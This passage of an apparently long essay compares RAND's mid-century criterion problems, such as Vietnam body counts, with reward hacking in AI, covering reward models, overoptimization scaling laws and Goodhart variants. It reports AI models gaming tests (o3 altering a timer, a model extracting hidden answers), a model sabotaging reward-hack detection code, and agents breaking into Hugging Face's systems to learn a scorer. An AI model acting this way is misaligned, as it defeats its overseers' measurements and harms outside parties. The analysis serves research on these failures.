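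Enthoven had seen a version of this danger in 1961. When McNamara considered requiring the services to show him all their studies, Enthoven advised against it because he expected superiors to press the people doing the studies to distort them. McNamara required it anyway and told Enthoven that it was his staff's job to keep the studies honest. A reviewer in Washington could check a study for hidden assumptions and redo its arithmetic, but could not check a body count by going back to the battlefield and recounting the dead.

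Economists were starting to pay more attention to how organizations behave. In *Organizational Structures and Planning*, part of a volume McKean edited, Schlesinger (1967) examined how an organization's structure influences its plans. In *Resource Allocation and Defense Planning in Retrospect and Prospect*, Wolf (1979) thought Hitch and McKean's book had stood the test of time remarkably well, but wanted future studies to pay more attention to implementation.

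The economist J. A. Stockfisch examined the problem of false information in a RAND report, *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* (1976). He was writing about peacetime budgets, but his argument also applies to Vietnam. Subordinates have a reason to shape the information they send to their superiors, because they know their superiors will use it to set their goals, judge their performance and divide up resources. An officer who exaggerates may please a superior and make a candid colleague look bad.

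Superiors expect this and try to counter it. They may set impossible targets to make people try harder, or send inspectors to collect more detail. Stockfisch thought that closer inspection could make matters worse, because subordinates would then manipulate the details too. They can because much of their work is uncertain. A general in Saigon could not find out what had happened in a jungle as easily as a city council can find out whether its sanitation department collects the rubbish twice a week.

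Stockfisch thought the cost-effectiveness studies of the 1960s had made the problem worse. Once McNamara's office used them to decide which weapons to buy, the services had to produce their own studies to defend their budgets. Some manipulated the data, but he thought they more often avoided collecting it. A service that wanted a new weapon had little reason to test it in the field if the test might reveal a fault and cost the service money. Enthoven also complained that the services gave Congress cost estimates they knew were too low, but he blamed the services, while Stockfisch blamed a system that rewarded them for doing it.

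Stockfisch used the Second World War as his example of healthy incentives. Resources were short, and people in the field wanted accurate answers because their survival could depend on them. Vietnam is a difficult case for this explanation because it was also a war, yet an officer whose men's lives were at stake could still gain from a false report. Reporting invented enemy deaths did not make his next patrol more dangerous and might help him get promoted.

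Stockfisch proposed that a service's budget no longer depend on its claims about particular weapons. In his example, the government decides that the Army should have 24 divisions, each with 50,000 men and $20,000 of equipment per man. That comes to $1 billion per division and $24 billion in all. If equipment lasts ten years on average, the Army gets $2.4 billion a year to replace it, whatever it chooses to buy. Buying an expensive new helicopter then leaves less money for other equipment, so the Army has a reason to find out whether the helicopter works. If mechanics find a way to make trucks last six years instead of five, the Army can keep the savings.

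Stockfisch recognized that a service with a fixed budget might buy many impressive units and leave them unready to fight. He therefore wanted civilian leaders to set readiness standards and fund readiness separately, with unannounced tests of randomly chosen units. An air squadron might have to deploy overseas at 24 hours' notice, fly 20 missions per aircraft within a week, and hit simulated targets with a required accuracy. Units that exceeded the standard could earn promotions for their commanders, extra leave or cash.

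These rewards would bring back part of the original problem, because a commander whose promotion depends on a bombing score has a reason to influence the scoring. Surprise tests would make cheating harder, but only if the scorekeepers had nothing to gain from a high result. A fixed budget would not have helped much with the body count, since officers in Vietnam were mostly competing for promotion rather than money. Stockfisch offered his scheme only as an illustration. He wanted the services to try different incentives and compare them over several years, because he was almost certain that any of them would have unexpected side effects.

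## AI systems that maximize the wrong measure

Many AI systems learn by trial and error from a number called the reward. When a system raises its reward or test score without doing what its designers intended, researchers call it reward hacking. Unlike an officer in Vietnam who made up enemy deaths knowing what the body count was for, a system can do this without any knowledge of the score's purpose, because its training depends only on the score.

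### How training uses a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scorer gives the result a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

Suppose a courier firm trains a chatbot to answer complaints about lost parcels, using the customer's rating from 1 to 5 as the reward. At first, half its replies explain the delay and get an average rating of 3, while the other half promise a refund and average 5. Training makes the promises more common until the chatbot offers nearly everyone a refund. Customers rate the chat before any money arrives, so the average rating climbs towards 5 even if the firm never pays.

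Training a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, takes far more ratings than people can supply. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. If it gives the two answers scores of r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

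1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)</sup>),

so a lead of one point means a probability of about 73 per cent. The reward model then takes the place of the people. In the standard procedure, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the language model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original version.

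A reward model learns whatever patterns are in people's choices, including some that have little to do with quality. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites several studies in which reward models gave higher scores to longer answers and heavier formatting. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Apologies may have predicted people's preferences reasonably well among the answers they compared, but a chatbot trained on those scores can raise its reward by apologizing when it has no reason to.

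### The boat that did not finish the race

A reward can go wrong even when it does not come from a learned model. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported one such case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal test of how well programs learn to race.

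The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explained the failure as a hazard of reward shaping, which means rewarding a program for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Shaping makes learning easier, because a program that never finishes a race would otherwise get no reward. But it can change which strategy is best. Suppose, using figures invented to match the 20 per cent, that a boat on the normal course passes 20 targets in two minutes and gets 100 points for each, or 1,000 points a minute. If it instead hits the same three targets each time they reappear, every 15 seconds, it gets 1,200 points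 a minute. If each target gave points only once, the boat would have to move on to keep scoring.

The game reported the score accurately. That score may have been a fair way to compare human players, who mostly want to finish, but it failed for a player whose training did not reward finishing.

OpenAI suggested that programs could learn from human demonstrations or feedback, and that a very small amount of feedback might have prevented the circling. Anyone who watched the boat could see what was wrong, but judging thousands of long written answers is harder, and a reward model trained to judge them is an imperfect proxy.

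### Pushing a learned reward too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a system pursues such a proxy. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in place of human judgment, and called its score for an answer the gold score. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. Because they could look up the gold score of any answer, they could see when the proxy score diverged from it.

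They pursued the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the results had moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the old and new systems give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities separate. For best-of-n,

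KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. They defined the distance d as √KL.

The average gold score, R, starts at zero for the original model. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted it well:

- for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In the first curve, α is the initial gain in quality per unit of distance, and β is the rate at which that gain shrinks as distance increases. In the second, α is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, and β again controls how fast the gain shrinks. The second curve probably does not hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The values of α and β depend on the method and the proxy, so researchers have to estimate them from data each time.

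Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. In both cases, further optimization makes the system worse than it was before any optimization.

The following table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. It also assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 per unit of distance, although its growth in the experiments was only roughly linear.

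| Answers sampled, n | Distance, d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

An engineer who saw only the proxy score would keep sampling. The answer he chose from 60,000 would be about as good as the best of four.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results accurately, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had.

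One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Given 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest. The tornado had a proxy score of 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, compared with 0.48. Results for single questions are more erratic than the averages, and with 30,000 answers the proxy's top choice was a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

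So the gold model also got the riddle wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments leave out this kind of error, the difference between the gold labels and what people want. Real training can suffer from both this error and the kind they studied.

They attributed the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. If the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy would learn to favour length. This would help at first, but eventually the proxy would favour answers so long that nobody wants them. Random error alone would only make quality rise more slowly than the proxy score. Writers on Goodhart's law distinguish these two mechanisms, among others.

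With a larger proxy, quality peaked later and at a higher level. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model five times as large barely changed when quality peaked. The usual penalty on distance had the same effect on quality as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings. The proxy score is still rising when quality peaks, so a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

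A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and use them to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that dividing reinforcement learning into k stages, each with its own reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

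### What later experiments found

Other researchers have found the same rise and fall in different kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that fit a language model to people's preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers. A simple quadratic in d fitted these results well, as did the reinforcement-learning curve, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for that curve's exact formula.

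Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not identify an explicit law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out this gap and tries to quantify how much pursuing an imperfect proxy limits the quality a system can reach.

Developers now often replace the single score with a rubric, a checklist that another model uses to mark each answer. This can make the reward easier to understand, but it does not remove the problem. In one experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions took a separate medical test. Its gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and was lower after another 360, while the proxy score went on rising to 72 per cent.

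Quality can also fall almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions and tested it on 320 different ones before and after training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right and improved on only four, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy score rose.

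*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy does not always do harm. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, just as a spillover that is the same for every option does not change a department's choice. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that training selects for.

*CriticHack* (2026) reports simulated robot-training experiments in which the robots succeeded at their tasks more often while one specific failure also became more common. Someone watching only for a fall in overall success would have missed the increase in that failure.

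### Leaving out something people value

The declines in these experiments were limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that under certain conditions the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their example was a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content variety and community well-being, but they reward only the first two because the others are harder to measure.

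The theorem rests on the following assumptions:

1. More of any feature is better, if the others stay the same.
2. The features compete for limited resources, so the system eventually has to lower one to raise another.
3. The proxy rewards only some of the features, and nobody changes it.
4. The system keeps going until its proxy score is as high as possible, or grows without limit.
5. A large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
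6. At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

The fifth assumption holds, for example, if each feature adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses, and if the way values and resource use add up meets some mathematical conditions.

Two features are enough to see how this works. Let x be viewing time and y the well-being of the community, with negative numbers for a community in bad shape. Limited screen space and attention mean that x + y cannot exceed 4. People's true utility is

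U = 2 − 2<sup>−x</sup> − 2<sup>−y</sup>.

The proxy is x alone, and the system starts at x = 0 and y = 4. (The functions are invented, but they meet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions.)

| Viewing time, x | Well-being, y | True utility, U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

The first two units of viewing time make people better off. After that, each unit adds half as much value as the one before, while each unit of well-being given up does twice as much harm as the one before. The proxy counts every unit of viewing time equally and leaves out the harm.

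Without the sixth assumption, people can end up better off than when the system started. If well-being could never fall below 1, for example, the system would stop at x = 3 and y = 1, with a utility of 1.38. The fifth assumption matters too, because if true utility were x + y, every trade would leave people exactly as well off as before. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the damage takes, and a real developer may notice a decline and change the proxy.

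Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. One was a side constraint that would keep every omitted feature at its present level. In the example, y would stay at 4 and x could not rise, so the constraint would prevent any improvement as well as any harm. Designers would also need a way to protect features they had failed to list.

The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. A person could reward viewing time until x and y are both 2, where the gain from a little more viewing time exactly equals the loss in well-being, and then stop the system. This works only if someone can still observe both features and the system changes things slowly enough for people to react, wastes no resources along the way, and leaves people free to change its objective.

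A proxy can fail even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight reward for a step towards a goal can cause severe failure. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points once and is followed by about 1,000 rounds with no reward, an average of roughly 0.1 points a round. If the designers add 5 points for each round spent at the step before the goal, a system that stays there averages 5 points a round and never reaches the goal.

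### Cheating on tests

METR, a non-profit group that tests what AI systems can do, found reward hacking in some of the most capable models of 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published that June, reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The rate was probably higher on the research tasks because o3 could see all of their scoring code. In one case, METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, and it altered the timer so that the program only appeared to be fast. METR then asked it ten times whether this was what the user wanted, a question the boat-racing program had no way to represent, and o3 answered no every time.

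METR later examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, summarized in its *Progress Report* (2026). *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. This horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

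METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating in ten and failing six. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 40 per cent if the tester discards the ten attempts that involved cheating. The time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so these tasks fall within it only if cheating counts as success.

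None of the methods gives the right answer automatically. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. The same method can also overstate the model's ability, because METR can only penalize the cheating it detects. Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

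METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model was not significantly better than the best existing systems at software and research tasks. It noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, but METR said this review did not change its conclusions.

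METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if future models showed far less misconduct, since training might have taught them only to avoid detection. A developer who rewards a model for a low rate of detected cheating is using another proxy.

### What else models learn

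In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an experiment on whether learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. The researchers gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on exercises from Anthropic's own training programme where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected.

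The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Ordinary safety training improved its answers in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it carried out longer tasks on its own.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated but mostly stopped behaving badly elsewhere. This suggests that the wider misconduct came partly from cheating against instructions, which may teach a model to act like someone who breaks rules in general.

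The researchers supplied the methods of cheating and chose exercises where those methods would work, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that a bad reward can cause harm well beyond the task it was meant to score.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked chiefly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Unlike the boat in the lagoon, which damaged only other boats in a game, these agents harmed a company that had no part in the test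 while pursuing a score.

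## How closely the RAND analysis anticipates AI failures

The navy in Hitch's example gets the best score for its escorts by keeping its ships in harbour, and OpenAI's racing boat got a high score by circling in a lagoon. Each score left out the main purpose, so an option that defeated it could score well. Other parts of RAND's account resemble AI failures less closely.

| RAND's account | AI | How alike they are |
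|---|---|---|
| A criterion that stands in for profit or victory | A reward that stands in for what the designers want | Same structure |
| Spillovers onto other departments | Side effects on things the reward leaves out | Similar |
| Repeated constraints on a bad criterion | Repeated patches to a bad reward | Same structure |
| Low-level criteria for departments | Rewards for steps within a task | Mostly alike in wording |

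McKean's analyst uses a criterion because he cannot calculate profit or welfare directly. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between a true objective and the proxy that an AI system learns from. The criterion and the proxy are both safe as long as they rank the available options as the true aim would.

In that paper, a proxy includes both the data a system learns from and the formula that scores it. For example, a developer may want a car that drives safely and comfortably but train it to imitate human drivers. The car's behaviour then depends on which drivers are in the data. McKean's motorcycle policeman had a similar problem, because his rule for judging speed came from chasing ordinary cars.

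For both spillovers and side effects, the true value of an option is its score plus the effects the score omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe negative side effects as the result of leaving out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to be important. Spillovers and side effects differ in how large the omitted effects can get. If a department's spillovers vary by at most d dollars across a short list of options, its choice costs the organization at most d. In the invented example of viewing time and community well-being, the omitted effect varies by about 1.4 while viewing time stays between 0 and 2, but by about 73 if viewing time can rise to 10. The bound still holds over the wider range, but it is too loose to be reassuring.

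Hitch warned against criteria that need constraint after constraint to prevent absurd results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI, where "one proxy chases the next". If OpenAI had changed the boat's score so that each target gave points only once, the boat would have had to leave the lagoon, but it could have hit every target on the course and stopped just before the finish. If another rule had made it finish, it could still have taken any amount of time. Each patch would have removed one bad result without rewarding a quick finish. Hitch could find absurd results on paper, though, while AI designers often find them only after training a system.

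The comparison between low-level criteria and rewards for intermediate steps is weaker. Organizations need low-level criteria to divide up decisions, while designers reward steps to make learning easier. A department's criterion also replaces the firm's profit. A designer usually adds the step rewards to the final reward, so a single program can trade them off against each other.

Designers can also fix step rewards by penalizing backward steps. If the boat gains 100 points for reaching a buoy and loses 100 for turning back from it, going in circles earns nothing. But the designer still has to know which steps to reward, and *AI Finds A Way* cites Stanley and Lehman's argument in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that the stepping stones to complex abilities are rarely intuitive or measurable. Dividing a job among several AI agents and giving each its own score would be a closer counterpart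 to suboptimization than step rewards are.

### Searching many options

Hitch's wartime analysts compared at most sixteen bomber formations. RAND sometimes compared far more options. Paxson's study covered 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber, but he generated them from variables he had chosen himself, and officers reviewed his recommendation and rejected it. A language model chooses among a practically unlimited number of texts, and an AI agent may act on its choice before anyone reads it.

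Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains why a wider search makes a flawed measure more dangerous. A powerful search for the highest score tends to find the options whose scores most exceed their true value, even if the system doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose a scoring error makes one option in a thousand look better than every sound option. An analyst who compares five random options has a 0.5 per cent chance of including a flawed one. With 1,000 options the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is more than 99.9 per cent. The criterion is equally flawed in each case, but an analyst who compares only five options will probably not discover the flaw.

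How much harm this does depends on the size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model,

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the effect is very weak, and choosing a higher M does not generally make G worse. But if huge errors are common enough compared with huge true gains, M and G are negatively correlated among the options with the highest M. The options that look best are then worse, on average, than some that look less impressive. The paper also warns that tests can miss this danger before people deploy an algorithm.

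So a developer cannot assume that a reward that worked for a weak system will work for a stronger one. *Alignment via Generalization* argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy. RAND's analysts had less reason to worry about this, because a new computer let them compare more bombers, but the bombers could not look for mistakes in the scoring.

### When people respond to the measure

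Paxson's calculations of damage per dollar did not change any aircraft. Wohlstetter's group considered how the Soviet Union would respond, but Soviet planners would have responded to the American bases rather than to RAND's way of ranking them. In Vietnam, by contrast, commanders' requests for body counts changed what soldiers did and reported.

The management scholar V. F. Ridgway studied this problem in a 1956 article, "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements". The accounting professor James R. Martin summarizes two of Ridgway's examples. In one, an employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews and found jobs for very few applicants. In the other, investigators had a quota of eight cases a month, so towards the end of the month they chose easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

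Ridgway did not think adding measures would solve the problem. A manager with several measures has to judge whether improving one is worth a loss on another. A composite score settles this by weighting each measure, but Ridgway reported that an Air Force composite led to antagonism between crews, lower morale and distorted communication.

McKean warned that a foreman who tries to minimize rejected parts may reduce the firm's profit. Ridgway added that people may respond to a number even if nobody intends it as a target. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* explains that they are likely to treat a measure introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. AI developers have an advantage because they can measure a system without changing it if they keep the result out of its training. They lose some of that advantage if they use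 the measure to choose which version to release.

Two better-known statements of the problem came in the 1970s. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples came from Vietnam, where Campbell's law covers both the officer who invents enemy deaths and the soldier who shoots a farmer to add to the body count.

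In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him and Campbell with noticing the problem independently. Goodhart's statement covers cases where nobody lies or has bad incentives. For example, a reward model may accurately predict which ordinary answers people prefer, but fail when a developer trains a system to maximize its score. Hitch and McKean had mostly asked whether a criterion fits the aim before anyone uses it, while Goodhart observed that the fit can get worse once it is in use.

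### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, which often occur together.

The regressional variant comes from ordinary error. A federal agency that builds the dams with the highest estimated gains will tend to pick dams whose gains it has overestimated. Suppose that the true gains of proposed dams average $10 million with a standard deviation of $3 million, that the agency's errors have the same standard deviation, and that both follow a bell curve. If the agency estimates a dam's gain at $16 million, the expected true gain is

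10 + 9/(9 + 9) × (16 − 10) = $13 million,

where each 9 is a standard deviation squared. Manheim and Garrabrant say that any inexact measure has this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless suggests that it is the easiest variant to deal with, because the agency can use probability theory to lower its estimates, as in this calculation.

In the extremal variant, the search goes beyond the range where the proxy worked. The motorcycle policeman's rule failed when a car outran him. A planner who uses the wartime escort data to justify a screen of 16 warships risks the same mistake, because Sternhell and Thorndike doubted that their line held that far. Going beyond the proxy's range is probably also the main reason quality fell in the reward-model experiments, since Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

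The causal variant occurs when the people using a measure act in ways that break its connection to the goal. The Americans did this in Vietnam when their bombing turned villagers into refugees and so raised the share of the population in secure areas.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals breaks the connection, as with the inflated body counts. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version involving incentives a Cobra effect, after a story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The communists in Vietnam also weakened the connection between American operations and enemy losses by avoiding battle, though the Americans had given them no incentive to do so.

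Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models that could use such strategies. OpenAI's o3 has since altered a timer to make its program look fast, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test's scorer worked. The formulas may therefore be unreliable for predicting when a capable agent's quality will peak.

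Some of the historical mistakes do not fit any of the four variants of Goodhart's law. When the delivery department chose trucks over air freight, its criterion left out important costs from the start. The department compared only three options, and its optimization did not break a relationship that had previously held. Paxson's first ratio similarly ignored later strikes. The criterion problem is therefore broader than Goodhart's law in this respect, and an AI developer can make the same mistake before training begins.

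### When a system learns a different goal

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two gaps in AI. One is between what developers intend and the objective they specify, the gap Hitch and McKean studied. The other is between the specified objective and what the trained model does.

Suppose a courier firm trains a robot to deliver parcels to the loading bay and rewards it only when a parcel arrives there. Every loading bay in training has a green door, so the robot learns to take parcels to green doors and gets a perfect score. The firm then sends it to a warehouse where the canteen has a green door and the loading bay has a brown one, and the robot takes the parcels to the canteen. The reward measured exactly what the firm wanted and would have passed all three of McKean's checks.

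*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes the argument that future systems smarter than people would have an incentive to hide their true objective until nobody could interfere. This version of the problem is more dangerous than the robot's mistake, which involves no such plan and would be obvious on the first day.

The closest counterpart in RAND's work to how an AI system acquires a goal is McKean's discussion of internal prices. A soldier with a clothing allowance forms his own criterion in response to the prices, and training also shapes a system's goal indirectly. But the soldier wanted money and dry feet before the Army set any prices, and the Army could predict what he would do with an allowance, whereas a developer does not know beforehand what a network will come to pursue.

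An officer who inflated his body count also had a goal of his own, which was promotion. Economists call it a principal–agent problem when one person acts on behalf of another whose interests differ. This concept explains how someone can pursue his own aims while appearing to serve his employer's, but not how a system that starts with no aims acquires the wrong one while being trained on a correct reward. Hitch and McKean describe no equivalent of this second problem.

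### Russell's "standard model"

Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, argues that AI has a "standard model" in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In his view, operations research, economics, statistics and control theory share this approach. He considers it a poor foundation for more powerful AI because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. For example, he argues that a social media algorithm that maximizes clicks can learn to manipulate users to make their clicks more predictable.

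Russell's description fits the mathematics of operations research, since a computer cannot find the best plan until someone defines "best". It also fits much of the practice, judging by Hitch's 1956 complaint that analysts chose their criteria casually.

It does not fit Hitch's view of what the job should be. He considered choosing a criterion the central problem of operations research and what distinguished it from other sciences. He also called his profession's treatment of criteria the "weakest link" in its chain, and said operations research could be no more scientific than that link.

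Russell and Hitch are describing different parts of the process. Russell says that the objective comes from outside the machine, while Hitch says that the analyst should not accept it ready-made from outside the analysis. In AI, the developer has the analyst's role and the training algorithm does the calculations. Some critics of Russell reply that few AI researchers think they have written down everything people want, and that researchers specify an objective only because their algorithms need one. This may be a fair defence of what the researchers believe, but Hitch's analysts could have said the same, and he still wanted them to choose their criteria more carefully.

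Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. McKean's analyst shared much of this uncertainty. McKean ended his 1953 lecture by telling researchers and clients to keep examining the higher-level objectives behind their criteria, whether they were choosing a delivery method or drawing up a budget. Under Russell's proposal, the machine would do some of this examining.

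### Anticipation and influence

Hitch and McKean anticipated the problem of proxy rewards by more than half a century, but others had doubted such measures earlier. *Holding Accountability to Account* describes a 1938 book by Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon on evaluating police, schools, libraries and other city services. Ridley and Simon concluded that quantitative measures were mostly inappropriate, because most services have several purposes that are hard to define and harder to weigh against one another. Simon later helped found the field of artificial intelligence.

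An earlier idea can resemble a later one without having influenced it. AI safety writers usually trace the proxy problem to other sources:

- *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) traces Goodhart's law to economics.
- *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites work on Goodhart's law and on principal–agent problems.
- *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls alignment an "age-old challenge" for economists and lawyers, and relates it to the common law of agency.
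- *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says only that the problem is "familiar from human contexts".

One search of research papers and one of the wider web found no AI safety text that names Hitch or McKean. This gives some reason to think that AI researchers reached the problem independently, though two searches could easily miss a citation.

RAND's influence on AI is much clearer in mathematics. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming there in the 1950s, and reinforcement learning still uses his equations to choose sequences of actions. The equations apply only once someone has decided what to reward.

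### How the remedies compare

RAND's main remedy was for analysts to use judgment and revise the objectives as they learned more. The RAND paper *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958) said that a good analysis starts and ends with the Air Force's objectives but may refine them along the way. It noted that the Air Force's stated objectives for the B-36 bomber had changed rapidly and partly conflicted. Hitch thought in 1960 that analysts could clarify objectives only if they gave up "false hopes for authoritarian or external solutions".

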